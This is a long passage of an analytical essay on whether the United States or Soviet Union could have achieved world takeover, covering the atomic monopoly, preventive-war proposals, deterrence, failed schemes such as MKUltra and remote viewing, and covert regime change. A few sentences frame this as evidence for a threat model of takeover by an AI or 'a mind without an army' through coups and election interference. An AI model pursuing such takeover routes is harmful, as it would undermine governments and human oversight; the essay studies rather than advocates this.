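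Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that in 1946 the B-29 could not reach targets on another continent from the United States, and that there were too few suitable bases overseas. *American bomb in Britain* (2016) describes an informal agreement that summer between the American and British air forces that American bombers could attack the Soviet Union from English airfields. The Strategic Air Command controlled the bombers, but a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs. Jacob Battle's report on the early command finds that in 1947 it had only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs and half the people it needed. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts the number of suitable bombers at about 60 in late 1948. Their crews would have needed five or six days to collect their bombs and reach a forward base. By January 1949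 the command had more than 120 such aircraft and six assembly teams.

### Whether the bombs would have won a war

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic attack would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The war plan, code-named Trojan, called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target and left it to another study to estimate how likely that was.

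Even on that assumption, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. It would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Soviet industry would lose 30–40% of its capacity, but could recover unless more attacks followed. The Soviet leadership would keep control of the population, and most Soviet people would become more determined to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although it would later run short of fuel and equipment.

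These estimates are plausible, since the Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the Second World War and still won. But the committee still saw great military value in the bomb. It called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly and described the advantages of using it early as "transcending". The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the conclusions, but noted that the oil industry would suffer much more than the average and regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion on something nobody could firmly evaluate. The committee had also studied only the opening month. It expected that defeating the Soviet Union would take a much larger war, including military, political and economic operations as well as bombing.

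### Proposals to use the lead

Some people wanted the United States to act before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. One option was a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. A milder option was an ultimatum demanding that the Soviet Union give up its atomic programme or face war.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who advised RAND, is the best-known supporter of preventive war, though the evidence is mostly second-hand. *Life* magazine reported in 1957, after his death, that when others talked of bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he asked why not today. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an online essay, retells the story as a fable in which a genius proposes an ultimatum of inspection or destruction and the politicians do not act on it. The essay attributes this to inertia, because the plan won no votes and made no company richer.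 The episode also shows a limit on persuasion, since von Neumann was one of the cleverest people alive and had access to senior officials, but could not get them to adopt the plan.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the plan could have worked. One objected that the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institution, including those of its allies, and would have had to punish every challenger for as long as atomic weapons remained dangerous. The essay's author replied that inspectors could concentrate on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore, very large supplies of electricity, and the small number of specialists. Another reader thought Stalin might have called the bluff, since he would have known that the Americans had few bombs and uncertain means of delivering them. Inspections would probably have been feasible in a country that had already surrendered,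 but concentrating on bottlenecks would not have helped the United States make the Soviet Union surrender.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell came to a similar position because he wanted a world government. He argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946 that willing countries should form an international authority with a monopoly on serious weapons, and that they should press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war. In a private letter of 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun western Europe before it lost, but he thought the war would still be worth fighting. Russell later denied having held such views, then admitted in a 1959 interview that he had held them and said he did not regret them.

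Several military officials were sympathetic to preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast that September, calling it a weapon of dictators.

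The American government itself proposed international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed for the purpose, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or control all the world's dangerous atomic work, from the mines onwards, and inspect countries for secret programmes. The United States would eventually hand over its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. If all the major powers had accepted the plan, one body would have controlled one of the world's main decisions, but it would not have been a takeover because they would have consented.

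The Soviet Union objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. It wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before settling the controls. The United States refused because it would have given up its bombs in exchange for a promise. The Soviets saw an equal risk in the American plan, which put controls first. They would have had to open their territory and stop their research while the United States kept its bombs during the transition, and the Americans would still have known how to build more if the agreement collapsed. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks reached a deadlock.

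### Could not, or chose not to

The United States may have been unable to take over the world in these four years because the bomb looked decisive but was not. Or it may have had the means, or been able to build them, and decided against it.

The small stockpile and the Harmon report favour the first reading, as does the monopoly's failure to win much smaller contests. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the western allies got round it by flying in food and coal. Since the United States could not quickly force the Soviet Union to lift the blockade, it was unlikely to persuade it to give up its independence.

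But the stockpile was small partly because the government had let it stay small. The Manhattan Project's monthly spending fell from $111 million in August 1944 to an average of $23 million in 1946, and Wellerstein describes how Groves's organisation decayed while Congress delayed deciding its future. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Once the government wanted more bombs, it got them quickly. The official count grew from 13 in 1947 to 170 in 1949 and 1,169 in 1953. If the United States had started this expansion in 1945, it could probably have had several hundred bombs by 1948. Truman did not want to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, and in July 1948 he refused to give the military custody of it, saying that it was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people.

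Historians also have reasons to take the second reading seriously. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), shows that ideas close to preventive war were much more common among American officials between 1949 and 1954 than their public statements suggested. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally rejected the idea in 1954. George Quester, a political scientist, treats American restraint as a puzzle in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), because a state that expected a hostile rival to get the bomb had a strong reason to act first. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) concludes that neither theories nor histories have fully explained American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons.

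The first reading is right that at any given time before 1949 the United States had too few bombs and too few soldiers to conquer the Soviet Union, let alone to occupy it and inspect every other country indefinitely. The second is right that it had so few because voters wanted the soldiers home, Truman found the weapon repugnant, and most officials thought the monopoly would last much longer than it did. These obstacles would not necessarily have stopped a dictator with the same factories. Such a ruler might have defeated the Soviet Union by about 1950, with terrible loss of life, but it is much less certain that anyone could have kept control of the world afterwards.

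The American monopoly is weaker evidence for the Cold War argument than it first appears, because the United States made no serious attempt to use it to take over the world. The years up to 1945 are more useful to sceptics, because they show how much industry it took to turn a correct idea into a single bomb.

### How the window closed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, still unaware of the test, the CIA reported that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Anyone who relied on that estimate and planned to use the monopoly just before it ended would have acted almost four years too late.

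The American lead in number of bombs grew after that day. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful, and 1,703 by 1954. But any American attack now carried the risk that a few Soviet bombs would fall on London or New York. Both countries then developed hydrogen bombs, which were hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, so even a few that survived an attack could do enormous damage.

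Deterrence is such a high barrier to takeover because the defender needs only a few missiles to get through, so an attacker has to destroy almost all of them. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others, it will destroy all of them about 81% of the time when there are four (0.95⁴). When there are 100, it will do so only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), and on average five will survive. Defenders can also improve their odds by hiding missiles in submarines or burying them in concrete.

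The Soviet Union was slow to build this kind of protection. In 1961 American officials discovered that it had four missiles able to reach the United States, all at one unprotected site, while the United States had about 40. An attack might well have destroyed those four, but the United States would also have had to destroy the Soviet bombers and submarines, and the shorter-range missiles that threatened western Europe. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance was achievable or safe.

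American and Soviet planners kept looking for a way to escape deterrence. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes a long series of American advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, each of which was supposed to give the United States the upper hand. The Soviet Union eventually matched them all. Neither superpower found a way to undo deterrence, though some people think AI could, for example by locating every submarine. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but President John F. Kennedy settled it with a bargain. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

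## Outlandish schemes and why they failed

Both superpowers also looked for an advantage in schemes much stranger than building bombers and missiles. American agencies paid for research on mind control and psychic spying, put a listening device in a cat, and tried to make it rain on an enemy's supply roads. Premise 3 of the Cold War argument relies on schemes like these as signs of a wide search, but they support it only if the people who ran them could tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. Declassified files, official inquiries and historians' research on eight of the schemes show fairly clearly which step went wrong in each.

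### Effects that did not exist

The CIA started looking for a method of mind control partly because it feared that the Soviet bloc already had one. In February 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, made bizarre confessions after his arrest. CIA (1975), an internal summary, describes this as the most famous early sign of Soviet interest in behavioural drugs. In April 1950 the agency's director approved $65,515 for interrogation teams that would use drugs, hypnosis and lie detectors, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a private research group that publishes declassified records. American, British and Canadian officials met the following year and agreed that neither the East nor the West had made revolutionary progress. They still thought the work should continue, because even small gains in knowledge would justify it.

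Allen Dulles authorised the main programme, MKUltra, in April 1953, soon after he became CIA director. Richard Helms, a senior official who later led the agency, protected it, and the chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), lists what the surviving papers showed: 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities and three prisons. Most of the researchers and institutions did not know that the CIA was paying. Fifty-six of the subprojects concerned the effects of drugs or alcohol, eight hypnosis, four magicians' tricks and one extrasensory perception. At least six involved giving drugs to people without their knowledge. In November 1953 Gottlieb's staff secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, an army scientist.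 Within about ten days he fell to his death from a New York hotel window.

The CIA never found what it was looking for. John Gittinger, one of its psychologists, told the Senate that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing by drugs or other exotic means did not exist. Communist interrogators had got their results by isolating prisoners and keeping them under stress for a long time. Gottlieb shut down the last of the research in June 1972. Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* quotes his explanation that the materials were "too unpredictable in their effect on individual human beings" to be useful. National Security Archive (2025) published testimony in which Gottlieb similarly judged LSD "probably not a high pay-off program".

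Some CIA papers are more positive. A 1952 memo called the questioning of two suspected double agents under drugs and hypnosis entirely successful. The CIA inspector general's 1963 *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* described the results as expensive and often unpredictable, but also mentioned "major accomplishments" in research and operations. The 1975 summary contradicts this, saying the agency never implemented its policy on using such drugs in operations. Gottlieb's verdict probably deserves the most weight, since he had spent two decades on the work and had good reason to defend it.

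The tests were also too poorly run to establish much. From 1955 Gottlieb's division drugged unsuspecting Americans in ordinary settings because it believed laboratory volunteers would not react the way people would in a real operation. The concern was scientifically reasonable, but this was a terrible way to address it. Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that the agents who watched the victims were not qualified observers and could seldom follow them beyond the first few hours. Philip Goldman, whom a CIA document named as monitor of the San Francisco tests, testified that he had checked the receipts but not asked what the man in charge there was doing.

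Stargate, the psychic spying programme, had better experiments. It was the last of several programmes on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe a place one has never visited. The CIA ran the first from 1972 to 1977, and military agencies continued the work until 1995. The programmes cost about $20 million in total. When Congress asked the CIA to consider taking the programme back, the agency paid for an outside review. The review, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), examined about 80 publications and drew on interviews with the viewers and the officials who had received their reports.

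In a typical later experiment, a viewer described a hidden photograph, and a judge compared the description with that photograph and, usually, four others. The judges picked the right one more often than chance would predict. But the experimenters kept using the same viewers, judge and photographs, so Mumford and colleagues could not tell whether psychic ability or a flaw in the method had produced the result. Outside the laboratory, the viewers' reports were vague and often wrong on specifics, and no one had ever used them to guide an operation.

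The review's two experts on psychic research disagreed. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the existing data were convincing and saw little point in further experiments meant only as proof. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, assessed the same government experiments, which ran, with a gap, from 1973 to 1994. He accepted that the hits were probably not due to luck, but he did not accept that psychic ability explained them.

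Even a weak effect would have been useful if it were real. Suppose viewers could pick the right photograph out of five a third of the time, instead of the fifth expected by chance. A single viewing would usually be wrong, but if a hundred viewers worked independently and spread their errors evenly, the right photograph would get the most votes more than nine times in ten. An agency could have used the same method to choose among five possible locations of a missile base. In more than twenty years nobody made anything like this work, which is a good reason to think the hits had an ordinary cause.

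### A weak effect

Rainmaking has a sounder scientific basis, because silver iodide can make water in some clouds freeze and fall. In Operation Popeye, from March 1967 to July 1972, the American air force released it into monsoon clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of tracks through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The Defense Department hoped that a longer rainy season would turn the tracks to mud. Officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that crews had flown 2,602 missions and that the operation had cost about $3.6 million a year.

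In a 1966 trial, more than four-fifths of the seeded clouds responded well, but a thick monsoon cloud may rain without seeding. The Defense Intelligence Agency later estimated that Operation Popeye had raised rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas, but nobody could verify this. Natural variation would have hidden a modest effect. If monthly rainfall has a standard deviation of 40% of its average, and seeding adds 10%, researchers would need about 250 seeded months and 250 unseeded ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Popeye lasted a little over 60 months.

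North Vietnam kept its supplies moving, and in the spring of 1972 it invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against hostile weather modification, which suggests that neither thought it was giving up much.

### Animals and people who did not cooperate

In the 1960s the CIA implanted a transmitter in a cat, hoping it would wander up to foreign officials and broadcast their conversations. The National Security Archive's *Acoustic Kitty Diagram* (2013) gives the cost as $15 million, and Smithsonian Magazine reports an estimate of up to $20 million, including surgery to deal with the cat's habit of wandering off when hungry.

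The best-known part of the story, that a car hit the cat on its first mission, may be false. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, said it happened, but Bob Bailey, one of the trainers, denied it. In Popular Science's *The CIA once trained cats to be Cold War spies*, Bailey insists that the project was serious and that the cat had learned to listen to human voices. Robert Wallace, who had run the CIA's technical service, said in 2013 that the agency dropped the project because the cat was too hard to train. According to WordDisk's *Operation Acoustic Kitty*, Wallace also said that surgeons removed the equipment and that the cat lived a long and happy life.

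In a March 1967 memo, the CIA called the work a remarkable achievement and said that cats could learn to move short distances. But View from LL2's *Mission Report* quotes the agency's conclusion that "environmental and security factors" in a real foreign setting ruled the method out. So the surgery and the radio seem to have worked, and the difficulty was getting a cat to follow a plan on a busy street.

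The plots to kill Fidel Castro depended on people, who were also hard to direct. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975, found concrete evidence of at least eight CIA plots between 1960 and 1965. Cuban officials give much larger numbers. The committee listed rifles, poisons and "other devices which strain the imagination", including a diving suit and an exploding seashell. Several never got past the planning stage or the laboratory.

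The plot that went furthest relied on American gangsters, whom the CIA offered $150,000. They twice got poison to Cuba, but the first man who was supposed to use it had either lost his access to Castro or become too afraid to act, and the second attempt also failed. In November 1963 a CIA officer offered a poison device to Rolando Cubela, a Cuban official who had agreed to help remove Castro, but Cubela was unimpressed with it. The Cuban police arrested him in 1966.

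The failure of all eight plots is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each had an independent 20% chance of success, all eight would still fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Even a successful plot might not have changed much, since CIA analysts judged in 1963 that if Castro died, his brother Raúl or another senior figure would probably take over with Soviet help.

### Failures of engineering

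In 1960 the American army proposed Project Iceworm, a plan to hide up to 600 nuclear missiles in about 4,000 kilometres of tunnels under the Greenland ice and keep moving them so that Soviet planners could never aim at them all. To learn whether people could live and build there, the army had already begun Camp Century, a base of covered trenches that cost about $8 million and had its own small nuclear reactor. The Danish government had allowed a research station and knew nothing of the plan for missiles. A Danish inquiry made the plan public in the 1990s.

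The ice moved faster than the engineers had expected. Walls crept inwards, the ceiling over the reactor sank, and crews had to keep cutting the snow back. The army shut down the reactor in 1963 and abandoned the camp a few years later. Erik Weiss's *Cold War Under the Ice* (2001) shows that politics had also turned against Iceworm. The navy already had missiles in submarines, which did the same job without needing Danish permission, and the army never won approval for its plan. Camp Century's most valuable product was probably an ice core scientists drilled there, which recorded about 100,000 years of climate.

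The Soviet Union's Skif project aimed to put a laser battle station in orbit to attack American satellites. Soviet designers had been working on such ideas since the 1970s, and the project became urgent after President Ronald Reagan announced a space-based missile defence in 1983. No suitable laser was ready, so engineers built an 80-tonne test version without one. According to Konstantin Lantratov's history of the project, Mikhail Gorbachev visited the launch site a few days before the flight and told the staff that he opposed taking the arms race into space.

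The new Energia rocket took off on 15 May 1987 and worked well. The spacecraft was mounted backwards on it and had to turn 180 degrees before firing its own engine. An error in the command sequence made it turn a full 360 degrees, so it fired the engine in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific, and the project did not recover.

### A scheme that could not decide anything

Project A119 was a US Air Force study of setting off a nuclear bomb on the Moon. It began in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Leonard Reiffel, the physicist who led the team of about ten, disclosed it in 2000. He said the main aim was to impress the world with a flash visible from Earth, and he thought the plan was technically feasible. Carl Sagan, later a famous astronomer, calculated how the dust cloud would spread. The Air Force dropped the idea in early 1959, apparently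 because it feared a public outcry and an accident at launch.

The Soviet Union also considered setting off a nuclear bomb on the Moon. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer, recalls in his memoirs that the physicist Yakov Zeldovich proposed the idea, then argued against it after calculating that the flash might be too brief in a vacuum for anyone to photograph. A successful explosion would have been a spectacle, but it would not have changed either country's army, alliances or missiles.

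| Scheme | Years | Cost or scale | Step that failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKUltra | 1953–64, successor to 1972 | 149 subprojects | Controlling a person's behaviour | No such effect |
| Stargate and predecessors | 1972–95 | About $20 million | Getting specific, reliable information | Probably no such effect |
| Operation Popeye | 1967–72 | 2,602 flights | Adding enough rain to stop supplies | Weak effect |
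| Spy cat | 1960s | $15–20 million | Directing the cat outdoors | Animal behaviour |
| Castro plots | 1960–65 | At least 8 plots | Getting a willing person close to Castro | Human behaviour |
| Project Iceworm | 1960–63 | 600 missiles planned, one camp built | Keeping the tunnels open | Engineering, then politics |
| Skif | 1970s–1987 | 80-tonne test craft | Turning the craft before firing its engine | Engineering |
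| Project A119 | 1958–59 | About ten researchers | Giving the air force a reason to go ahead | Nothing to gain but prestige |

### What more thought could have changed

Thinking harder would have helped most with the schemes that could not have decided anything even if they had worked. The air force needed no experiment to see that a flash on the Moon would not move any Soviet divisions, and Zeldovich found another weakness with a calculation. CIA analysts needed only desk work to see the problem with killing Castro. A more careful check might also have saved the Skif test flight by catching the faulty commands on the ground, but the project would still have lacked a suitable laser.

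In Greenland, by contrast, glaciologists knew that ice flows, but the army needed measurements from the site to know how quickly a trench of a given size would close. A brilliant engineer might have asked for a season of measurements before building a town there. That test would have been cheaper than Camp Century, but the engineer would still have needed to run it.

It is harder to say whether more intelligence would have saved the schemes that relied on people and animals. Better judges of character might have chosen different Cubans, or realised that gangsters would care more about their money than about Castro. A more persuasive or perceptive actor would gain most here, though it would still have to test whether a particular man would keep his nerve. The cat's trainers could learn what distracted a cat in traffic only by taking one outdoors. Waiting sometimes works better than thinking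 or testing. Wallace told National Geographic that better surveillance devices arrived very quickly in the 1980s, and these left little need for a trained cat.

Better thinking could not have created an effect that didn't exist, but it could have shown the researchers sooner that there was nothing to find. A few years of well-designed remote viewing experiments, with new judges and new photographs, might have settled what two decades of work left in dispute. To recognise failure sooner, MKUltra's managers would have needed to keep proper records, but in 1963 the inspector general found that only two people knew the whole programme and that most of what they knew was not written down.

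### The successes that no longer look strange

A list of failures is misleading if people stop calling a scheme outlandish once it works. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret plan by the CIA and the air force to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. The satellite would drop its film in a capsule, and an aircraft would hook the capsule's parachute in mid-air. Nobody had yet brought anything back from orbit. None of the first twelve launches, made under the cover name Discoverer, returned a capsule.

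If Corona had been cancelled before its thirteenth flight, it could have seemed at least as absurd as the cat project. In August 1960 the thirteenth flight returned an empty capsule, and the fourteenth returned a roll of film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Corona did much to show American officials in 1961 how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and it kept flying until 1972.

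The CIA branch that wired the cat was also in charge of spy planes. The National Security Archive's *From Satellites to Psychics* (2001) describes a single release of files that covered breakthroughs in aerial reconnaissance, a rather negative assessment of a psychic's attempt to describe a Soviet research site, and the cat. Although its headline was about the cat, the Associated Press's *CIA gets smart, scratches idea to use spy cats* reported the same release and called the planes and satellites "resounding successes".

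The objection is right that some of the superpowers' unusual ideas worked, and Corona was one of them. But Corona's success does not show that any of these ideas came close to giving a superpower control of the world. Corona gave the United States knowledge, much of it reassuring, but knowing where many missiles were did not give American leaders a safe way to destroy them.

Corona also had a long run of failures, but they were easier to learn from than those of remote viewing. Its rockets, cameras and capsules went wrong in different ways, and engineers could often identify the fault and correct it before the next launch, whereas nobody knew what to correct when a remote viewer described the wrong building.

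### What may still be secret

The record of MKUltra has a very large gap because Gottlieb and Helms had its files destroyed in 1973. Seven boxes of financial papers survived only because they had been misfiled. O'Neill (2026) told Congress that he had since gone through some two hundred boxes at the University of California, Los Angeles, and found letters between Gottlieb and Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist who worked for the programme. Kinzer (2026) testified that even his own book on Gottlieb had uncovered only a small portion of MKUltra. According to International Business Times UK's *What Was MK-Ultra?*, James Erdman, a CIA officer, alleged in May 2026 that the agency had taken back 40 boxes of files on MKUltra and the Kennedy assassination while another office was preparing them for release. Nobody has shown what the boxes contain.

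The known schemes are probably worse than the full set, because agencies have good reason to hide a method that still works, whereas investigators and journalists tend to expose scandals. The government kept Corona's pictures secret until 1995, more than twenty years after the last flight. Other useful inventions may well still be secret.

Control of the world would be much harder to hide. If either superpower had found a reliable way to control foreign leaders, it would have had strong reasons to use it in Vietnam, in Afghanistan or in the last years of the Soviet Union, and the outcomes suggest that neither had one. It is hard to rule out that an unused method still exists in a file, but people who had spent decades looking for an advantage would have had to find the greatest one and never use it.

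Kinzer also argues that Gottlieb, who concluded that mind control was a myth, may have been right only about his own time, since neuroscience and artificial intelligence have advanced enormously. This point is harder to answer, because a failed search shows that the searchers could not find or build something with the tools they had. It is weaker evidence about what somebody could build with later tools.

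### A wide search, badly managed

Remote viewing cost less than $1 million a year on average, and $20 million in total. If a reliable psychic who could locate every Soviet submarine was worth $10 billion to the United States, even a 1 in 500 chance of finding one would have justified that spending. On that reckoning, the decision to start was defensible, but continuing for so long is much harder to defend. In 1988 a National Research Council panel reported that it had found little or no support for remote viewing, yet the government kept funding it for seven more years.

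MKUltra had the same fault, with far worse consequences for its victims. In 1952 the director of its predecessor reported that his staff could find no new techniques clearly better than the old ones, but the search continued for another twenty years. Fear of the other side helped keep the programme going. The 1963 inspection reported considerable evidence that enemy services were "highly proficient" in manipulating behaviour, although the CIA's own psychologist had concluded at about that time that they relied on isolation and stress. Secrecy also kept out sceptical colleagues who might have stopped the programme.

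The superpowers therefore did search widely, but they were slow to abandon ideas that were not working and wasted some talent on them. Most of these schemes were meant to overhear a conversation, slow down some trucks, protect some missiles or remove one man, so even complete success would not have defeated the other superpower. Only mind control and psychic spying might have led to something like takeover, the first by giving command of foreign leaders and the second by revealing every hidden missile, but nobody could find the effects they depended on.

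## Covert overthrow and election interference

The superpowers mostly used covert action to try to change who governed other countries, by backing coups, arming rebels and helping friendly parties in elections. A mind without an army might attempt the same things, since they depend on money, messages and willing local people. Scholars have counted many of the results, so the evidence goes beyond a few famous cases.

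In 1948 the American government set up the Office of Policy Coordination, a branch of the CIA, to carry out covert action. The office grew very quickly, according to the Church Committee's history of the CIA.

| | 1949 | 1952 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 302 | 2,812, plus 3,142 overseas contract workers | About 20 times |
| Budget | $4.7 million | $82 million | About 17 times |
| Overseas stations | 7 | 47 | About 7 times |

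George Kennan, who had proposed the office, expected it to act only occasionally and thought years might pass without any need for it. It became more active because of the Korean War, a series of bold presidential directives, and its own practice of judging officers by the number and importance of the projects they started. The figures are therefore a good measure of how hard the United States tried, but not of how well it chose its projects.

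### Sixty-four attempts

In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke (2018) tried to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. O'Rourke searched government archives and presidential libraries, and included a case only if at least three primary documents confirmed it. Each case is a whole campaign against a country, so three coup attempts in Guatemala count as one. The list contains 64 covert attempts and six overt ones, in which American forces acted openly.

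The side the United States backed came to power in 25 of the 64 covert attempts, or 39%. Four of the six overt attempts succeeded. American leaders mostly chose covert action anyway because it was cheaper and they expected failures to stay hidden. But in more than 70% of cases, someone publicly accused the United States of meddling at the time.

Success varied a great deal with the method. Some campaigns used more than one, so the rows below add up to more than 64.

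| Method | Campaigns | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a party win an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Backing a military coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Supporting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Arming or aiding dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The most successful methods are the ones where American help may have mattered least. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties that received secret money were already ahead in the polls. Without those four campaigns (two were in Italy), the overall success rate falls to 21 out of 60, or 35%. Coups are harder to judge. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whom O'Rourke cites, found that 48% of all coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. If the thirteen American-backed coups had only had those odds, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that at least nine would succeed. American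 help probably improved plotters' chances, but the CIA could also choose to back the more promising ones.

The best operations might still be secret, but according to O'Rourke, the CIA's own internal reviews, including one its director ordered in the 1970s, contain no successes missing from the list. A few suspected cases, such as a possible coup plot in Iraq in the early 1960s, are absent for lack of documents. Even ten undiscovered successes would raise the success rate only to 35 out of 74, or 47%. A more serious limitation is that the list covers only the United States, because other governments have not opened their records to the same extent.

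### Elections

Another political scientist, Dov Levin, introduced a dataset of cases from 1946 to 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to decide who won an election abroad, in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016). There were 117, according to Oxford University Press' *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, or about one in every nine competitive national elections for control of the executive. The United States was responsible for 81 and the Soviet Union or Russia for 36. Roughly two-thirds were secret. The methods included paying for campaigns, spreading damaging stories about opponents, and publicly promising aid or threatening to withdraw it. Levin's *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025) extended the coverage to 2014 and searched again for cases missed in the earlier period, which increased the total by 37.4%.

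Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average, and that open interventions worked better than secret ones. In a two-party contest, a three-point gain would turn a 48–52 defeat into a 51–49 win, but a party heading for 40% would still lose.

The estimate comes from comparing elections with and without interference, after allowing for other influences on voting, such as economic growth. But superpowers did not choose elections at random. If they tended to help parties that were about to win anyway, the true effect is smaller than three points, and if they mostly rescued parties in trouble, it is larger. Local parties also had to cooperate, and a party organised enough to use foreign money well may have had other advantages that the estimate does not account for. The figure is best read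 as a plausible average, and is weak evidence of what any particular payment achieved.

Public threats and promises worked better than secret help, but only a state with aid to give or withhold can make them credibly. An actor with intelligence alone would mostly have to rely on secret methods, which were weaker.

### Iran, 1953

The overthrow of the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, is probably the CIA's most famous success, and it nearly failed. Mossadegh took office in 1951 and nationalised the British company that controlled Iran's oil. Removing him was risky. He had resigned in July 1952 in a dispute with the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, over who should appoint the war minister. *Zendebad, Shah!*, an internal CIA history, reports that huge crowds demanded his return, 69 people died, and the shah took him back within five days (Koch 1998).

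The British and American governments agreed in 1953 on a plan in which the shah would sign decrees replacing Mossadegh with General Fazlollah Zahedi, and the army would enforce them. Donald Wilber, one of the planners, later wrote the CIA's first history of the operation, *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (1969). It records that the agency gave its Tehran office $1 million to spend on bringing Mossadegh down.

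The plan depended on the shah, who did not want to take part. According to the National Security Archive, the American ambassador warned early on that the army would not play its role without the shah's active cooperation. Iran Chamber Society, drawing on the CIA's secret history, says Kermit Roosevelt, the officer in charge in Tehran, kept pressing him. On 10 August the shah agreed to meet the plotters but still refused to sign. Roosevelt then sent word that he would leave in disgust unless the shah acted within days, and the shah signed on 13 August.

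On the night of 15 August, Mossadegh's guards arrested the colonel who came to deliver the decree. Mossadegh had dozens of people arrested, Zahedi went into hiding and the shah fled the country. On 18 August CIA headquarters cabled Roosevelt that the operation had been "tried and failed" and should stop, according to Foreign Policy's *64 Years Later, CIA Finally Releases Details of Iranian Coup*.

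The next day the government fell. Crowds came out for the shah, soldiers joined them, and tanks shelled Mossadegh's house. Roosevelt had stayed in Tehran, where he and his Iranian agents had spent the previous days spreading copies of the decrees and paying people to pose as communists and riot. But *Zahedi Is In Definite Control*, an American report written soon afterwards, found "a large element of spontaneity" in the movement and genuine shock in Tehran at the shah's departure. Army units from the provinces also joined Zahedi, who rode in a tank to rally people. Nobody can now say precisely how much the CIA contributed, partly because, as Koch explains, it destroyed most of its operational files in 1962 to free up space.

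The coup in Iran is good evidence that a small group with money and a talent for persuasion can help bring down a government. However, Iran already had a monarch whose signature carried legal weight, officers who would obey it, and a general ready to take over. Roosevelt could push these people, but he could not have succeeded without them. He also did not foresee how the coup would succeed, since the plan he had carefully prepared failed.

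### Albania, 1949–54

Around the time the covert branch began to expand, it tried to overthrow Enver Hoxha's communist government in Albania. Frank Wisner, who ran the branch, called the operation a clinical experiment to see whether larger ones could work elsewhere. O'Rourke writes that Albania looked like an easy target because it was poor, mountainous and cut off from the rest of the Soviet bloc, and many Albanians disliked Hoxha. American analysts thought 1,000 to 2,000 men from abroad could start a successful revolt, though Hoxha had an army of 65,000 and a security force of 15,000.

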